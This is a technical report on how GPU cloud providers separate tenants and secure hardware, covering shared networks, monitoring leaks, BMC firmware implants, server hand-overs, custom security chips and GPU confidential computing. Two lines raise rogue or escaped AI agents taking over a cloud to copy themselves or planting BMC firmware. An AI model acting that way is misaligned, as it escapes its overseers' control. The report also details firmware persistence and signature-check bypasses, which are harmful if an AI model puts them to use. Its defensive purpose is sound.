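An intruder who takes over a control plane can also use the GPUs for other work. After the findings came out, Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, warned that rogue agents would next try to take over a neocloud to run more copies of themselves. *ClusterMAX 3.0* (Nanos, Harshe and Kruse, 2026) quotes this prediction and describes Sutskever as a neocloud customer.

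### Network rules that miss the fast network

Kubernetes network policies apply to ordinary internet-protocol traffic, but GPU training clusters also use remote direct memory access (RDMA) to move data between servers' memory. RDMA bypasses the operating system's network software, where the policies take effect, so even a correct policy does not restrict this traffic.

*Multi-tenant Kubernetes Use Cases for AI, Secure Computing and Data Services* (Watson, Kawafi and colleagues, 2026) describes work to separate containers' network traffic on Isambard-AI, a British national supercomputer in Bristol. Its high-speed fabric, HPE's Slingshot, uses numbered virtual networks much like VLANs. Without changes, containers on the same server would have shared access to the fabric's devices, and Kubernetes could not have kept their traffic over the fabric apart.

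One approach that has been adopted uses a modified driver and network library to tie each container's access to its network namespace. Linux sets the namespace from outside the container, so a program inside can't change it, even though it can sometimes change its user identity. Each protected job then gets its own network number, and the switches block traffic between that number and any other.

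InfiniBand also carries RDMA traffic but has different controls, so a neocloud needs both good Kubernetes policies and correct P_Keys. A customer who tests one still doesn't know whether the other is set up correctly.

### One token for everyone's monitoring data

Monitoring systems are easy to neglect because customers don't store their work there. When Nanos and colleagues tested one provider, they received a dashboard built with Grafana, a common program for displaying measurements. It showed their own four machines and, by mistake, one that belonged to somebody else. The provider corrected the dashboard after they reported it.

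The testers then found that the Grafana dashboard fetched measurements from Prometheus, the program that collected them, with an access token that could read every tenant's records. Only the dashboard filtered the results by tenant. When the testers queried Prometheus directly, they received logs and measurements from all the other tenants, including AI research institutions, banks, telecoms companies and the national intelligence agency of the country where they were testing.

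The data included:

- how busy each GPU was, and how much data moved between GPUs
- the names of projects and running programs
- how full the directories on the storage system were
- request counts and response times for language models
- measurements from firewalls and switches
- the customers of companies that were reselling the GPUs

They also found web administration pages on other tenants' servers that may have had a known flaw, but did not test them because the servers weren't theirs.

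A competitor could have learned a good deal from these figures, though not enough to rebuild a model. GPU activity shows when a lab starts and stops a large run, and a carelessly chosen project name can reveal what the lab is working on. Request counts show how much customers use a product. An intruder could use the same records to identify the servers, the programs running on them and the devices that protect them.

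The provider patched the exposure within a week, and the testers confirmed the fix. The fault was simple, but customers could not have found it from the dashboard, which correctly showed them only their own records. The data store itself has to refuse requests for another tenant's records.

### What a sound design looks like

A single mistake should not expose one tenant to another. The table lists the design flaws that Nanos and colleagues describe alongside safer arrangements drawn from their recommendations, NVIDIA's guidelines and CoreWeave's practice.

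| Shared system | A design that one mistake can defeat | A sounder design |
|---|---|---|
| Frontend network | One network for everyone, with firewall rules between tenants | A virtual network for each tenant, with firewalls as a second layer |
| InfiniBand fabric | A partition for each tenant, but a default partition open to all | Limited membership of the default partition, an M_Key for each port, a random SA_Key |
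| Kubernetes | Namespaces, or separate control planes on shared servers | A control plane and servers for each tenant |
| Storage | One network that all tenants can reach | Storage inside the tenant's virtual network, with permissions on every volume |
| BMCs, switches and DPUs | Management connections that tenants can reach | A separate management network, with no path from one BMC to another |
| Monitoring | One token for all data, filtered on the dashboard | A token for each tenant, checked where the data is stored |
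| Operator's access | A permanent key to all servers | Temporary access that the tenant approves, with a record of what staff did |

Most of the work of separating customers is ordinary cloud engineering. It is harder to decide when the operator's staff should be able to log in. If they always can, anyone who steals their credentials can too, but making them wait for approval may leave a broken server down overnight.

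### How the providers' designs compare

CoreWeave once used much the same design as the provider whose shared cluster failed in 2026. On its older platform, CoreWeave Classic, tenants had namespaces in a shared Kubernetes cluster, with vCluster on top. Patel and colleagues judged this design insecure, and wrote in March 2025 that CoreWeave had abandoned it a couple of years earlier. Each tenant now has its own Kubernetes cluster. According to vCluster, CoreWeave had to build the replacement from scratch, which took years and a large team. Private nodes have been generally available in vCluster since August 2025, so a smaller provider that still shares nodes among paying customers no longer has to build the alternative itself.

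CoreWeave doesn't put two customers on one server. It separates customers in its network cards and also gives each one a partition key (P_Key) on the InfiniBand fabric. It offers SHARP, which speeds up training by letting the switches do part of the calculation, but for customers with the strictest requirements it won't run SHARP on a shared fabric.

The BMCs are on a separate network, where they can reach the control plane but not each other, and CoreWeave has disabled the connections between a server's operating system and its BMC. Very large customers can reach only the BMCs in their own servers, through a controlled entry point. Staff need the customer's approval for privileged access, and the system records their sessions, including keystrokes.

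Nanos and colleagues call CoreWeave the only neocloud with a "hyperscaler mentality". In their own tests, its clusters met all their criteria. A tenant can check some of this design from inside a cluster but can't verify every staff login, so part of their praise probably rests on what CoreWeave told them. They also heard complaints that the restrictions go too far. Users couldn't use common tools for measuring processor and GPU performance, and some worked around a missing system service by leaving programs running in open terminal sessions.

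Nebius (using KubeVirt) and Crusoe (using Cloud Hypervisor) put customers in virtual machines even when one customer takes the whole server. They do this partly to isolate networks and partly because virtual machines make storage easier to manage. The customer has root only inside the virtual machine, so the provider can enforce network rules outside it. CoreWeave's customers control the physical server's operating system, so CoreWeave has to enforce network rules on separate hardware. Both approaches can be sound. The warning against relying on virtual machines alone applies to customers who share a server, and matters little when each server has only one.

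Lambda and CoreWeave differ most clearly in staff access to customers' systems. Lambda keeps standing access to managed Kubernetes clusters, whereas CoreWeave asks for approval. Attackers could therefore also use Lambda staff accounts to get into a cluster that holds a lab's weights.

Amazon also enforces separation on its own network hardware, and CoreWeave's design follows the same principle. For fast traffic between servers, Amazon offers its Elastic Fabric Adapter, while many neoclouds use InfiniBand. Customers using Amazon's adapter therefore don't depend on the provider setting P_Keys correctly. That rules out one kind of mistake but doesn't show how well Amazon has configured its own system, and many companies never ask about configuration. Patel and colleagues found that many enterprises have no security checklist for cloud providers because they expect the standard they are used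 to from hyperscalers.

At least one large customer does ask about tenant isolation. Patrick Wendell, a co-founder of the data company Databricks, said he had spoken to "top" neoclouds that lacked a basic understanding of it, and had found only one with safeguards strong enough for him to consider it for his customers' workloads. Asianet Newsable's *CRWV, NBIS And IREN Rally In A ‘Good Day’ For Neoclouds* reports his remarks alongside Nebius' announcement that Databricks had chosen it for AI research. Nebius may be the neocloud he meant, but he didn't name the company, and a customer can accept weaker separation for its own research than for its customers' data.

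## What the previous customer can leave behind on a bare-metal server

Two customers can harm each other by using the same server one after the other. Suppose tenant A rents a bare-metal server with eight GPUs for a weekend. The provider then installs a fresh operating system and rents the server to tenant B, an AI lab. A had root access to the physical machine and could have changed parts of it that the new operating system doesn't replace. A may also have left data that B can read.

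### Where a server keeps its state

| Part | Contents survive without power? | What a reinstall clears | What the provider has to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disks | Yes | Some of the old data | Send each drive an erase command, or destroy its encryption key |
| Main memory | Only briefly | Some of the old data | Cut the power or overwrite the memory |
| GPU memory | Only briefly | Nothing reliably | Cut the power or overwrite the memory |
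| BMC firmware, settings, accounts and logs | Yes | Nothing | Reflash (rewrite) the firmware, reset the settings, change the passwords |
| BIOS, the firmware that starts the server | Yes | Little or nothing | Reflash it and reset the settings |
| Network cards, including DPUs | Yes | Nothing | Reflash them |
| GPU and SSD firmware | Yes | Nothing | Compare it with the maker's version and reflash it if necessary |

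*Lights Out* (Moore, 2026) points out that a reinstall writes only to the server's disk, while the BMC keeps its firmware, settings and accounts on a separate flash chip. The disk may also still hold the previous customer's data, because the installer overwrites only the space the new system needs and SSDs have reserve areas that an operating system can't address. Memory is easier to clear because it loses its contents soon after the power goes off, although a quick restart may not clear it.

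The BMC is the most attractive place to hide something because it can read the server's memory, restart the server and supply its boot disk. Bare-metal customers also have unusually direct access to it, because many servers have an internal connection between the operating system and the BMC that requires no password. On OpenBMC, an open-source firmware that several large manufacturers build on, Moore found that anyone with root on the server gets administrator rights over this connection. CoreWeave disables the connection, which removes an important route to the BMC.

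Implants in the GPU's own firmware are more speculative. In *GPUs, the next frontier for security professionals*, Gould (2026) warns of a compromise that survives reboots and disk wipes, but his example is a flaw in virtual-GPU software (CVE-2024-0146), not an actual implant. He works for Stealthium, which is developing threat detection for GPUs.

### Cloudborne

Eclypsium, a firmware security company, tested a real hand-over in 2018 on SoftLayer, IBM's bare-metal cloud. It chose a data centre with few servers of one type, so it would have a good chance of getting the same machine twice. After renting a server, the researchers noted its serial number and confirmed that the BMC had the latest firmware. They changed a single bit of that firmware, inside a comment in a text file, and loaded the altered version onto the BMC. They also added a BMC user with administrator rights.

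The researchers returned the server, then rented machines from a different account until they got it back. IBM's clean-up had removed the extra user but left the altered firmware in place, along with the BMC's logs and root password. The altered bit was harmless, but a real implant could have survived the same way. Eclypsium says any customer could have made the change without hacking skills. The researchers named the weakness Cloudborne.

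Eclypsium reported the problem to IBM on September 6, 2018. IBM acknowledged the report, later sent the researchers to a different contact form, and then stopped answering. It published its response on February 25, 2019, the day before Eclypsium's own publication. The Register (2019) reports that IBM promised to reflash every BMC with factory firmware, erase the logs and generate new passwords before giving a server to the next customer. The reflash would include BMCs that already reported the current version, because a version check would not have caught firmware like Eclypsium's, which had the same version number as the original. According to Tech Monitor, Eclypsium said that it still had unauthorised access on the morning of February 26, so IBM may have announced the fix before finishing it.

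The two companies also disagreed about the severity. SC Media reports that IBM rated it low because BMCs have little memory and processing power and each customer's BMCs are on a private network. Eclypsium rated it 9.3 out of 10. Eclypsium has the better argument about the BMC itself, which doesn't need much processing power to copy keys from the server's memory. IBM's private networks do make it harder for an implant to spread to other customers' BMCs.

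An attacker can't choose who rents the server next but can afford to try often. Gould puts the revenue from a GPU at $5 to $12 an hour, so an hour on an eight-GPU server would cost less than $100 if the provider rents by the hour. Suppose one server in a hundred carries an implant and the provider assigns servers at random. A lab that rents eight servers has about an 8% chance of getting at least one with an implant, and a lab that rents 100 has about a 63% chance. A single compromised server may be enough for the attacker if it holds credentials for the checkpoint storage.

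### BMC flaws from 2024 to 2026

The most serious recent case is CVE-2024-54085, a flaw in MegaRAC, the BMC firmware that AMI supplies to many server makers. The Stack lists Asus, ASRock, Gigabyte, HPE and Lenovo among those affected. MegaRAC trusted requests that appeared to come from the server itself, so an attacker on the network could fake that origin and create an administrator account without a password. In June 2025 CISA (2025) added the flaw to its catalogue of known exploited vulnerabilities. Eclypsium's *A Historic First* describes it as the first BMC flaw in the catalogue. CISA's alert doesn't identify the attackers or their victims, so it isn't evidence that anyone used the flaw against a GPU cloud.

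Supermicro took three attempts to fix a different problem, which is more similar to Cloudborne. Its BMCs are supposed to accept only firmware with Supermicro's digital signature. *Broken Trust* (Ivanov, 2025) explains that the BMC used a table inside each new firmware image to determine which parts of the image to check. An attacker could therefore move the genuine, signed parts to an unused area, direct the check there and put malicious code in their original place.

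Supermicro released its first patch, for CVE-2024-10237, in January 2025. Ivanov and his colleagues at Binarly, another firmware security company, bypassed it and found a similar flaw in newer boards, then bypassed the fixes for those problems too. Ivanov (2026) concludes in *Have you patched?* that the third round of patches, released in January 2026, works. His reservations are that Supermicro still signs firmware with the same keys and that, on one of the boards he examined, the new checks run in a part of the BMC that an attacker with root there could tamper with.

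The newer boards also had a root of trust, a hardware component that checks firmware before it runs. It covered only the first stage of the BMC's start-up, so Binarly's altered system still ran. A provider that advertises a root of trust should be able to say which firmware it checks.

| Flaw | Affected hardware | What an attacker needs | Known exploitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2024-54085 | Servers with AMI's MegaRAC firmware, from many makers | A network connection to the BMC | Yes, according to CISA |
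| CVE-2025-12006 | About 40 Supermicro products, mostly older | Administrator rights on the BMC | None known to Supermicro |
| CVE-2025-12007 | About 80 Supermicro products, mostly newer | Administrator rights on the BMC | None known to Supermicro |
| Command injection found by CoreWeave | 23 Supermicro boards | Administrator rights on the BMC | None known to Supermicro |

Supermicro rates both signature flaws 7.2 out of 10, partly because an attacker must already have administrator rights. A lower score for that reason is reasonable for an ordinary company's server, but a bare-metal customer may be able to get those rights through the internal connection. In the Cloudborne test, the researchers gave administrator rights to an extra user account of their own.

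CoreWeave's red team, which attacks the company's own systems to find weaknesses, discovered the last flaw in the table, according to Supermicro. This is good evidence that CoreWeave examines the BMCs it buys. Nvidia has done similar work, and its *Analyzing Baseboard Management Controllers to Secure Data Center Infrastructure* reports 18 vulnerabilities in BMC firmware and nine working exploits.

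More flaws are coming. In August 2026 Moore, who founded the security company runZero, presented 123 confirmed findings across 31 vendors, nine of them critical. Most require a valid login. His team used language models to read the decompiled firmware and test possible flaws, using 38 billion tokens in a month, so well-funded attackers can presumably do the same. He also scanned 130,448 management devices inside corporate networks. An attacker without a password could easily have taken over 8% of them before his research, and 29% with the new flaws. These were not neocloud networks, but the results show how important it is to keep customers off the management network. In 2026 tests, Nanos and colleagues found that some GPU clouds had left BMC networks open to tenants.

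Attackers do use BMCs. Moore's examples include the ransomware JungleSec in 2018 and iLOBleed, an implant that investigators found in HPE servers in 2021. iLOBleed survived reinstalls of the operating system and could wipe the server's disks. When an administrator tried to upgrade the BMC's firmware, iLOBleed faked the upgrade and stayed in place. In July 2026 the security company Lava counted 24,650 BMCs on the public internet that give out password hashes before login, according to The Hacker News' *24,650 Internet-Exposed BMCs Disclose IPMI Password Hashes Before Login* (2026). Moore's scan found almost the same number after he excluded decoys. SecurityBrief reports that extortionists had left ransom notes on some exposed BMCs.

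None of these cases shows an implant passing from one cloud customer to the next. Such an implant would be hard to notice, though.

### Leftover GPU memory

LeftoverLocals (CVE-2023-4969), published by the security firm Trail of Bits in January 2024, is the best-known leak of leftover GPU data. The leak is from local memory, a small, fast store on the GPU chip for a program's intermediate results. The affected GPUs didn't clear this memory between programs, so a second program could read what the first had left. Each read yields little, but a language model runs many small GPU programs to answer one prompt. Gould puts the total leak at about 181 megabytes per query, enough for an attacker to reconstruct the model's answer.

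Trail of Bits found LeftoverLocals in GPUs from AMD, Apple, Qualcomm and Imagination, but not in Nvidia's, so it poses little risk to customers who rent Nvidia GPUs. Apple fixed the flaw in its newer chips, while AMD announced a mode that administrators have to switch on. Anyone who shares an AMD GPU with other customers should ask whether the provider has enabled that mode.

LeftoverLocals works while the spy and victim take turns on the same GPU, perhaps many times a second. Clearing memory only when a server changes hands would not have stopped this leak, so the GPU or its driver has to clear local memory after each program. On a bare-metal server rented to one customer, the spy would already have to be running code inside that customer's environment.

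When a server passes from one customer to the next, the larger concern is the GPU's main memory, which can hold many gigabytes of model weights. The provider can clear it once, between customers, by overwriting it or cutting the power. Gould advises customers to automate the overwriting themselves rather than rely on a cloud's default settings.

### The hand-over a provider should run

A sound procedure has seven steps, and their order matters:

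1. **Isolate the server.** It should have no connection to other customers' networks or to other BMCs until the end of the procedure.
2. **Cut the power completely.** Switching the server off isn't enough, because the BMC runs on standby power for as long as the machine is plugged in.
3. **Verify or reflash the firmware.** This includes the BMC, BIOS, network cards, GPUs and drives. The provider should write or check the BMC's firmware by a route that doesn't depend on the BMC, since iLOBleed could simulate an upgrade.
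4. **Erase the disks.** This comes after the firmware check because a drive with altered firmware could report an erasure that never took place.
5. **Replace the BMC's credentials.** The provider deletes old accounts and logs and sets new passwords and keys. If it did this before reflashing, an implant could record the new passwords.
6. **Attest.** The provider collects signed evidence from the hardware about its firmware and compares it with the expected versions.
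7. **Release the server.** If anything doesn't match, the machine goes to an investigator, not to the next customer.

NIST, the American standards agency, covers much of this in two general guides. Its *Platform Firmware Resiliency Guidelines* (2018) recommend hardware that protects firmware from unauthorised changes, detects such changes if they occur and can restore a trusted version. Its *Guidelines for Media Sanitization* distinguish clearing a disk, which prevents data recovery with ordinary tools, from purging it, which should also prevent recovery with laboratory techniques. Destroying the encryption key can count as purging if the drive encrypted everything from the start. Purging is the sensible minimum for a disk that has held model weights.

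IBM's 2019 promise covers the third and fifth steps for the BMC. Amazon says in its documentation for EC2, its server rental service, that the hypervisor sets a virtual machine's memory to zero before another customer can use it, and that Amazon resets every block of storage. This deals with leftover data, but a bare-metal server has no hypervisor to do this, and its firmware also needs to be checked. CoreWeave's measures protect the BMC during the rental, which makes tampering less likely, but the BMC still needs to be checked at the end.

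Other providers do much less. Nanos and colleagues list the lack of automated provisioning for hardware, firmware and operating systems as a common design flaw, because providers without it recycle machines from one tenant to the next instead of setting them up from scratch. They saw signs of this at the provider whose tenants shared a Kubernetes cluster. They also note that reinstalling a server doesn't reflash its DPU, a programmable network card, so the next tenant can receive a machine that seems new but has an altered card.

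Whether a provider carries out the whole procedure probably depends on automation. An engineer can reflash one server by hand, but nobody will do it reliably for thousands of servers while customers are waiting. The GPUs also earn no revenue during the checks.

### What a departing lab leaves behind

A lab can leave checkpoints, training data, container images, access tokens and login keys on a server's disks. If the provider hands the server on without erasing the disks, the next customer may be able to read this data. In the Cloudborne test, the new customer could have learned some of what the previous customer had been doing from the BMC logs that survived.

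The lab can protect most of what it leaves on a server by encrypting the local disks with its own keys from the first day and destroying the keys when it leaves. Waiting until the end to erase the disks is riskier, because a broken server may not start and the provider may take it away for repair with the data still on it. The lab should also replace every credential that was ever on the server. Encryption doesn't protect against an implant in the BMC, which can read the keys from memory while the server is running.

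Long leases for a single customer make these problems rarer. A lab that rents a newly built cluster for several years is the first tenant on most of its servers and has far fewer hand-overs than a customer who rents by the hour. But the provider has to replace servers and drives that fail during the lease. The replacement may have had another tenant, and the old hardware may go to a repair shop or another customer. The remaining equipment can also change hands when the lease ends or if creditors seize it.

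An intruder can also plant firmware during the lease. Anyone with root on one of the lab's servers, including an escaped AI agent, could alter the BMC. The lab would then reinstall the operating system and wrongly believe it had removed the intruder. Since the provider controls the firmware, a lab needs a contract that requires the provider to run the full hand-over procedure after a suspected break-in, as well as between customers.

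## Security hardware: custom chips at the hyperscalers, standard servers at the neoclouds

A lab usually can't check the firmware on a server it rents, so the provider has to. Amazon, Google and Microsoft have designed their own chips to do this. Neoclouds typically buy servers from manufacturers such as Dell or Supermicro, and many add Nvidia's BlueField cards to isolate customers from one another.

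### Amazon's Nitro System

On a conventional cloud server, the provider's management software shares the main processors with customers' programs. Amazon has moved nearly all of that software to separate computers called Nitro Cards. According to AWS's *The components of the Nitro System*, the cards handle networking, storage and all commands from the control plane, while customers' work runs on the main board. The cards also encrypt stored data and keep the keys in their own memory, where neither Amazon's staff nor customers' programs can reach them.

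One of the cards, the Nitro Controller, is the server's root of trust. It works with the Nitro Security Chip on the main board when the server starts:

1. The Controller checks its own firmware in stages, starting from code fixed in its chip. If anything has changed, it can't decrypt the data it needs to continue, and Amazon takes the server out of service.
2. The Security Chip holds the main processors and the BMC in reset, so they can't run any code yet.
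3. The Controller verifies the BIOS, the BMC's firmware and all other system firmware.
4. The Security Chip releases the processors and the BMC.

The Security Chip also stops the main processors from rewriting firmware while the server runs. Bare-metal servers have no hypervisor to do this, so the chip itself blocks the method that the Cloudborne researchers used at IBM.

When customers rent virtual machines, AWS adds a small hypervisor with no shell or network software. AWS says nobody can log in to a Nitro server or read a customer's memory, and that staff do maintenance through a limited set of logged commands. AWSInsider (2024) reports that AWS makes the same claim for servers with Nvidia GPUs, such as its P4 and P5 types. Wilson (2026) writes in *Overview of the AWS Nitro System* that the restriction is part of AWS's service terms.

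Amazon hired NCC Group, a British security consultancy, to review these claims in late 2022 (Redford 2023, *Public Report*). In *AWS Nitro System gets independent affirmation of its confidential compute capabilities*, Liguori quotes NCC Group's finding that there were no gaps "as a matter of design". NCC Group also confirmed that no employee can put code directly onto a server. It reviewed the architecture, so its findings are good evidence that the design makes sense and weaker evidence about any particular server. The review is also more than three years old.

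In June 2026, Amazon released a new part of the hypervisor with a mathematical proof that it keeps virtual machines apart. The proof is 330,000 lines long, according to Wilson. According to Saidi's *AWS Nitro Isolation Engine*, the proof covers the commands that start, run and shut down a virtual machine, and assumes that the processor and the compiler work correctly. So far, only servers with Amazon's Graviton5 processors have this component, so the P5 lacks it. Amazon plans to let third parties inspect the code and the proofs.

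### Google's Titan

Titan is a small security chip between a processor and the flash memory that holds its boot firmware. Google's *Titan hardware chip* describes a start-up sequence similar to Nitro's. Titan keeps the processor in reset while it tests its own memory and verifies its own firmware. It then checks the signature on the boot firmware, which the processor can't read until the check succeeds. Titan checks later updates the same way.

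Google also releases each machine's credential to the operating system only if the measurements taken during start-up are correct. A server with altered firmware therefore can't prove its identity to Google's other systems, even if it starts.

Titan doesn't stop an authorised employee from logging in, so Google requires more than one person to approve administrative actions. This is meant to prevent a single dishonest employee or stolen account from doing serious damage. Google's rule is weaker than Amazon's claim that no employee can log in at all, but Google also offers confidential computing, which uses the processor's hardware to keep administrators out of a customer's data.

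Google's threat model includes a bare-metal customer who searches the server for a vulnerable component, hides something in it and attacks the next tenant. The threat model also covers servers that Google didn't design, such as its X4 machines. On these, Google's own processors relay the management traffic, so Google doesn't have to rely on the manufacturer's login security. A neocloud could put a similar relay in front of a Supermicro BMC.

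Outside reviews have covered related parts of Google's system. NCC Group began examining selected parts of Private AI Compute, a Google cloud service, in spring 2025, and another published review concerns encryption keys in a storage product. Neither is a review of Titan. Outsiders can inspect OpenTitan, an open-source project that Google contributes to and uses in its chips, but they can't learn from it how Google has configured its servers.

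### Microsoft's chips and the shared Caliptra design

Azure Boost does much the same job as the Nitro Cards. It moves Azure's control software from the main processors to a separate controller, which admits a server to Azure only if its security configuration is approved, according to Microsoft's *Protecting Azure Infrastructure from silicon to systems*. Microsoft has also designed its own BMC, Hydra, with a built-in root of trust.

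Cerberus is a separate chip with an identity that an attacker can't copy. Microsoft's *Project Cerberus* says the chip's measurements can validate the firmware of the server, the BMC and all peripherals, including network cards. Microsoft checks servers before they accept customers' work. One reason, according to its *Platform integrity and security overview*, is that thousands of machines go through maintenance every day.

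Azure Boost separates the control software from customers' work, but this alone doesn't prevent the hypervisor from accessing a customer's memory. Microsoft and Google both point to confidential computing for that protection.

Someone with access to the board can tamper with the slow connection between a separate security chip and the firmware it checks. Caliptra avoids this weakness because manufacturers build it into the processor or GPU. Microsoft, Google, AMD and Nvidia developed it together, and anyone can examine the design.

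Microsoft used to review its hardware's security internally. In 2023 it set up OCP SAFE with Google and the Open Compute Project, an industry group that shares hardware designs. Approved outside firms now review manufacturers' firmware under this scheme. A lab would still have to ask which components of its Azure servers have passed, because a review of one device doesn't cover the others.

### BlueField cards and the tenant with root

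BlueField cards are Nvidia's DPUs, and each one is a complete Arm computer with its own memory, Linux system and BMC. Nvidia's reference design for GPU clusters nearly requires BlueField-3 for external connections.

In host-trusted mode, the default of BlueField's two trust settings, an administrator of the server can also manage the card through an internal connection called RShim. This is reasonable in a company's own data centre, where the administrator works for the company that owns the card. In a bare-metal cloud, however, the server's administrator is the tenant, so the default lets the tenant manage the card that is supposed to contain them.

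Zero-trust mode treats the server as untrusted. It disables RShim, restricts firmware changes from the server, and blocks access to debugging tools and hardware counters. To the tenant, the device looks like an ordinary network card.

Nanos and colleagues checked for the RShim connection from inside tenants' environments. When they published in August 2026, they had tested only a handful of providers and had found the connection on at least one host. They don't claim to have changed anything on the card. The sample is too small to estimate how common the mistake is, but the consequences could be severe, because a tenant who controls the card could change the rules that separate tenants from one another.

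Nanos and colleagues also mention CVE-2025-23299, a flaw in a management interface of BlueField and ConnectX cards that may let a highly privileged user run their own code. They argue that an open RShim connection lets an attacker reach the flaw directly. Nvidia's advisory doesn't list RShim as the affected component, so this link is less certain than the misconfiguration.

A tenant's changes to the card survive a reinstall of the server because the card keeps its firmware and Linux system in its own storage. In host-trusted mode, the server can install a complete new system on the card using Nvidia's documented procedure. If the provider forgot to disable this feature, a hostile tenant could replace the card's software without exploiting an unknown flaw. Providers should therefore both use zero-trust mode and reflash the card between tenants.

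### How much of Nitro a neocloud can buy

CoreWeave has come close to building a Nitro equivalent from standard parts. Nanos and colleagues compare the role of its BlueField cards with that of Nitro and Azure Boost. CoreWeave's servers verify firmware signatures at startup, and the company collects signed evidence of each server's firmware versions before the scheduler can assign it work. It also scans for firmware flaws with Eclypsium's tools.

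| Provider | Check before customers' work starts | Limits on the provider's staff | Outside examination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Nitro Controller verifies all system firmware before the processors run | No login to servers; limited, logged commands | NCC Group reviewed the design |
| Google | Titan verifies boot firmware before the processor can read it | Approval by several people; optional confidential computing | NCC Group reviewed parts of an AI service, not Titan |
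| Microsoft | Cerberus measures server, BMC and peripheral firmware | Control software on a separate controller; optional confidential computing | Approved firms review manufacturers' firmware |
| CoreWeave | Signature checks at start-up, then firmware attestation | Customer approval for privileged access; recorded sessions | SemiAnalysis tested clusters as a tenant |

Most of the table comes from the providers' own descriptions. For a lab worried about insiders, one important difference in those descriptions is that CoreWeave's staff can get privileged access if the customer approves it, whereas Amazon says no such access exists.

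Hyperscalers' GPU servers still contain standard parts alongside the custom chips. Amazon's P5 uses Nvidia GPUs, with Nvidia's firmware and driver. SemiAnalysis's version checks on Azure included firmware for Nvidia's ConnectX cards, so Azure has to patch the same kind of network card as a neocloud. Nitro or Cerberus can help detect tampering with a component, but they don't remove flaws from the manufacturer's genuine firmware.

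### Confidential computing on GPUs

Confidential computing protects data while a program is using it, and is meant to keep that data even from the machine's operator. It also gives the customer evidence from the chips themselves. Nvidia offers it on its Hopper and newer Blackwell GPUs.

The processor first creates a confidential virtual machine, whose memory the host can't read. The GPU then proves its identity with a key that Nvidia built into the hardware, and signs a report on its firmware and settings. The lab can check this report before sending the key that decrypts the weights. Once work begins, data travels encrypted between the virtual machine and the GPU, and a hardware firewall blocks the host from accessing the protected part of the GPU's memory.

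*The Serialized Bridge* (Yin and Wang, 2026) measured the overhead on a server with eight Blackwell B300 GPUs. Yin and Wang both work at Phala, which develops confidential-computing services.

| Test on B300 GPUs | Normal mode | Confidential mode | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matrix multiplication | 1,574 teraflops | 1,570 teraflops | −0.2% |
| Copying data to the GPU, one program context | 55.5 GB/s | 11.3 GB/s | −80% |
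| Answering requests at a limited rate, GPT-OSS-120B | 1,193 tokens/s | 1,180 tokens/s | −1.1% |
| Generating text, Qwen3.6-27B | 3,302 tokens/s | 2,873 tokens/s | −13% |
| Generating text, Gemma-4-26B | 5,583 tokens/s | 4,040 tokens/s | −28% |
| Time to first token after restoring saved context, Qwen2.5-3B | 405 ms | 935 ms | +131% |

Calculations inside the GPU take almost no extra time because the hardware restricts access to GPU memory without encrypting it. The delays come from the connection between the GPU and the virtual machine. Each copy takes about 330 microseconds to prepare, and copies within one program context run one at a time. Software for serving models normally makes many small copies and is designed to overlap them.

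Better software recovers much of the performance lost in confidential mode. Turning off one scheduling feature closed 57% of the gap for the Qwen text-generation test. A redesigned loader cut the time to load GPT-OSS-120B in confidential mode from 287 seconds to about 8. A lab that tries the mode with default settings may therefore wrongly conclude that it is too slow.

Most of these results come from single runs, and they measure models answering requests, not training. Training keeps the GPUs busy with large calculations, which is encouraging, but it also writes checkpoints and exchanges data between servers, so a lab would have to measure its own workload.

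### Several GPUs, and then a whole cluster

On Hopper, a confidential tenant with several GPUs takes all the connected GPUs in a server. The B300 server can divide its GPUs into groups of one, two, four or eight for different tenants, who share the server's NVLink switches. Yin and Wang ran two confidential tenants at the same time, each with two GPUs, and neither could see the other's GPUs. Data moved between a tenant's two GPUs at 510 GB/s.

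The operator's Fabric Manager software decides how the switches route this traffic. The tenant can verify its virtual machine and its GPUs, but not Fabric Manager or the routes. It has to trust the operator for those, which confidential computing was supposed to avoid. The problem is probably smaller when one lab has all eight GPUs, since no other tenant shares the switches. Yin and Wang couldn't complete their eight-GPU test because of a software bug.

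A large training run needs many such servers, and their traffic crosses InfiniBand or another network. Yin and Wang left that case for future work. Google and Microsoft describe confidential computing for GPU or AI work, but a service that protects one GPU or one server doesn't necessarily protect a training cluster. It is unclear whether any hyperscaler or neocloud sells confidential computing for a full cluster, including the network.

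Labs prefer bare metal, but Nvidia's confidential mode works with a confidential virtual machine, so a lab would have to set one up itself on a server whose BIOS the provider controls. AWS lets customers obtain signed evidence of the software that started on their virtual machines, but the protection from Amazon's own staff depends on Nitro, which Amazon designs and operates.

Many rented GPUs offer the tenant no attestation. *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (Alpay and Alpay, 2026) proposes a substitute that needs no help from the provider. A program measures how long different parts of the GPU take to reach different regions of memory, and the pattern of delays serves as a fingerprint. The fingerprint stayed stable through six hours of full load on one GPU. By adding network measurements, the researchers placed a rented B200 within 44 kilometres of its claimed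 data centre.

This method could expose a reseller who swaps in a cheaper GPU. It is less certain to detect a swap between two GPUs of the same model, because the main comparison was between two different products, an RTX 5090 and an RTX PRO 6000. It also can't detect altered firmware.

### Attacks by someone who can open the server

Signed attestation reports are less trustworthy when an attacker has physical access to the server. In October 2025, academic researchers published TEE.fail, an attack that places a device costing less than $1,000 between a server's processor and its DDR5 memory. They recovered keys that Intel processors use to sign attestation reports, and showed that an attacker could use such keys to undermine Nvidia's GPU attestation too. A lab could therefore receive a convincing report from a machine that wasn't protecting its data.

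The attacker has to open the server, so a remote criminal can't do it alone, but a dishonest technician employed by the neocloud or its landlord might. Google's list of physical threats also includes plugging a malicious device into the server and freezing a memory module so it keeps its contents while someone carries it away. Confidential computing makes theft by the operator's staff much harder, but the lab still needs to know who can enter the building.

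### Custom chips against standard parts

The main argument for custom hardware is that it gives the cloud provider more control over security. Amazon designed the Nitro Controller, the Security Chip and their firmware, so it doesn't have to wait for another company to supply protection against a bare-metal tenant rewriting a BMC. Neoclouds that bought Supermicro servers had to wait for a third round of patches before firmware signature checks worked. Amazon also uses Nitro under all its modern servers, whereas a neocloud with servers from several manufacturers must maintain several kinds of firmware and set the BlueField mode correctly on every card.

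But outsiders can't buy a Nitro server and take it apart, so they depend on Amazon's documents, its contract and reviews it commissions. A flaw in a design used across the whole fleet could also affect many customers at once.

Anyone can buy a Supermicro board, and independent researchers found the flaws in its signature checks. Attackers can study the same boards, so this scrutiny helps only if the manufacturer fixes the flaws and the neocloud installs the fixes. Nvidia gives providers in its embargo programme advance notice of flaws, so they can prepare patches before publication.

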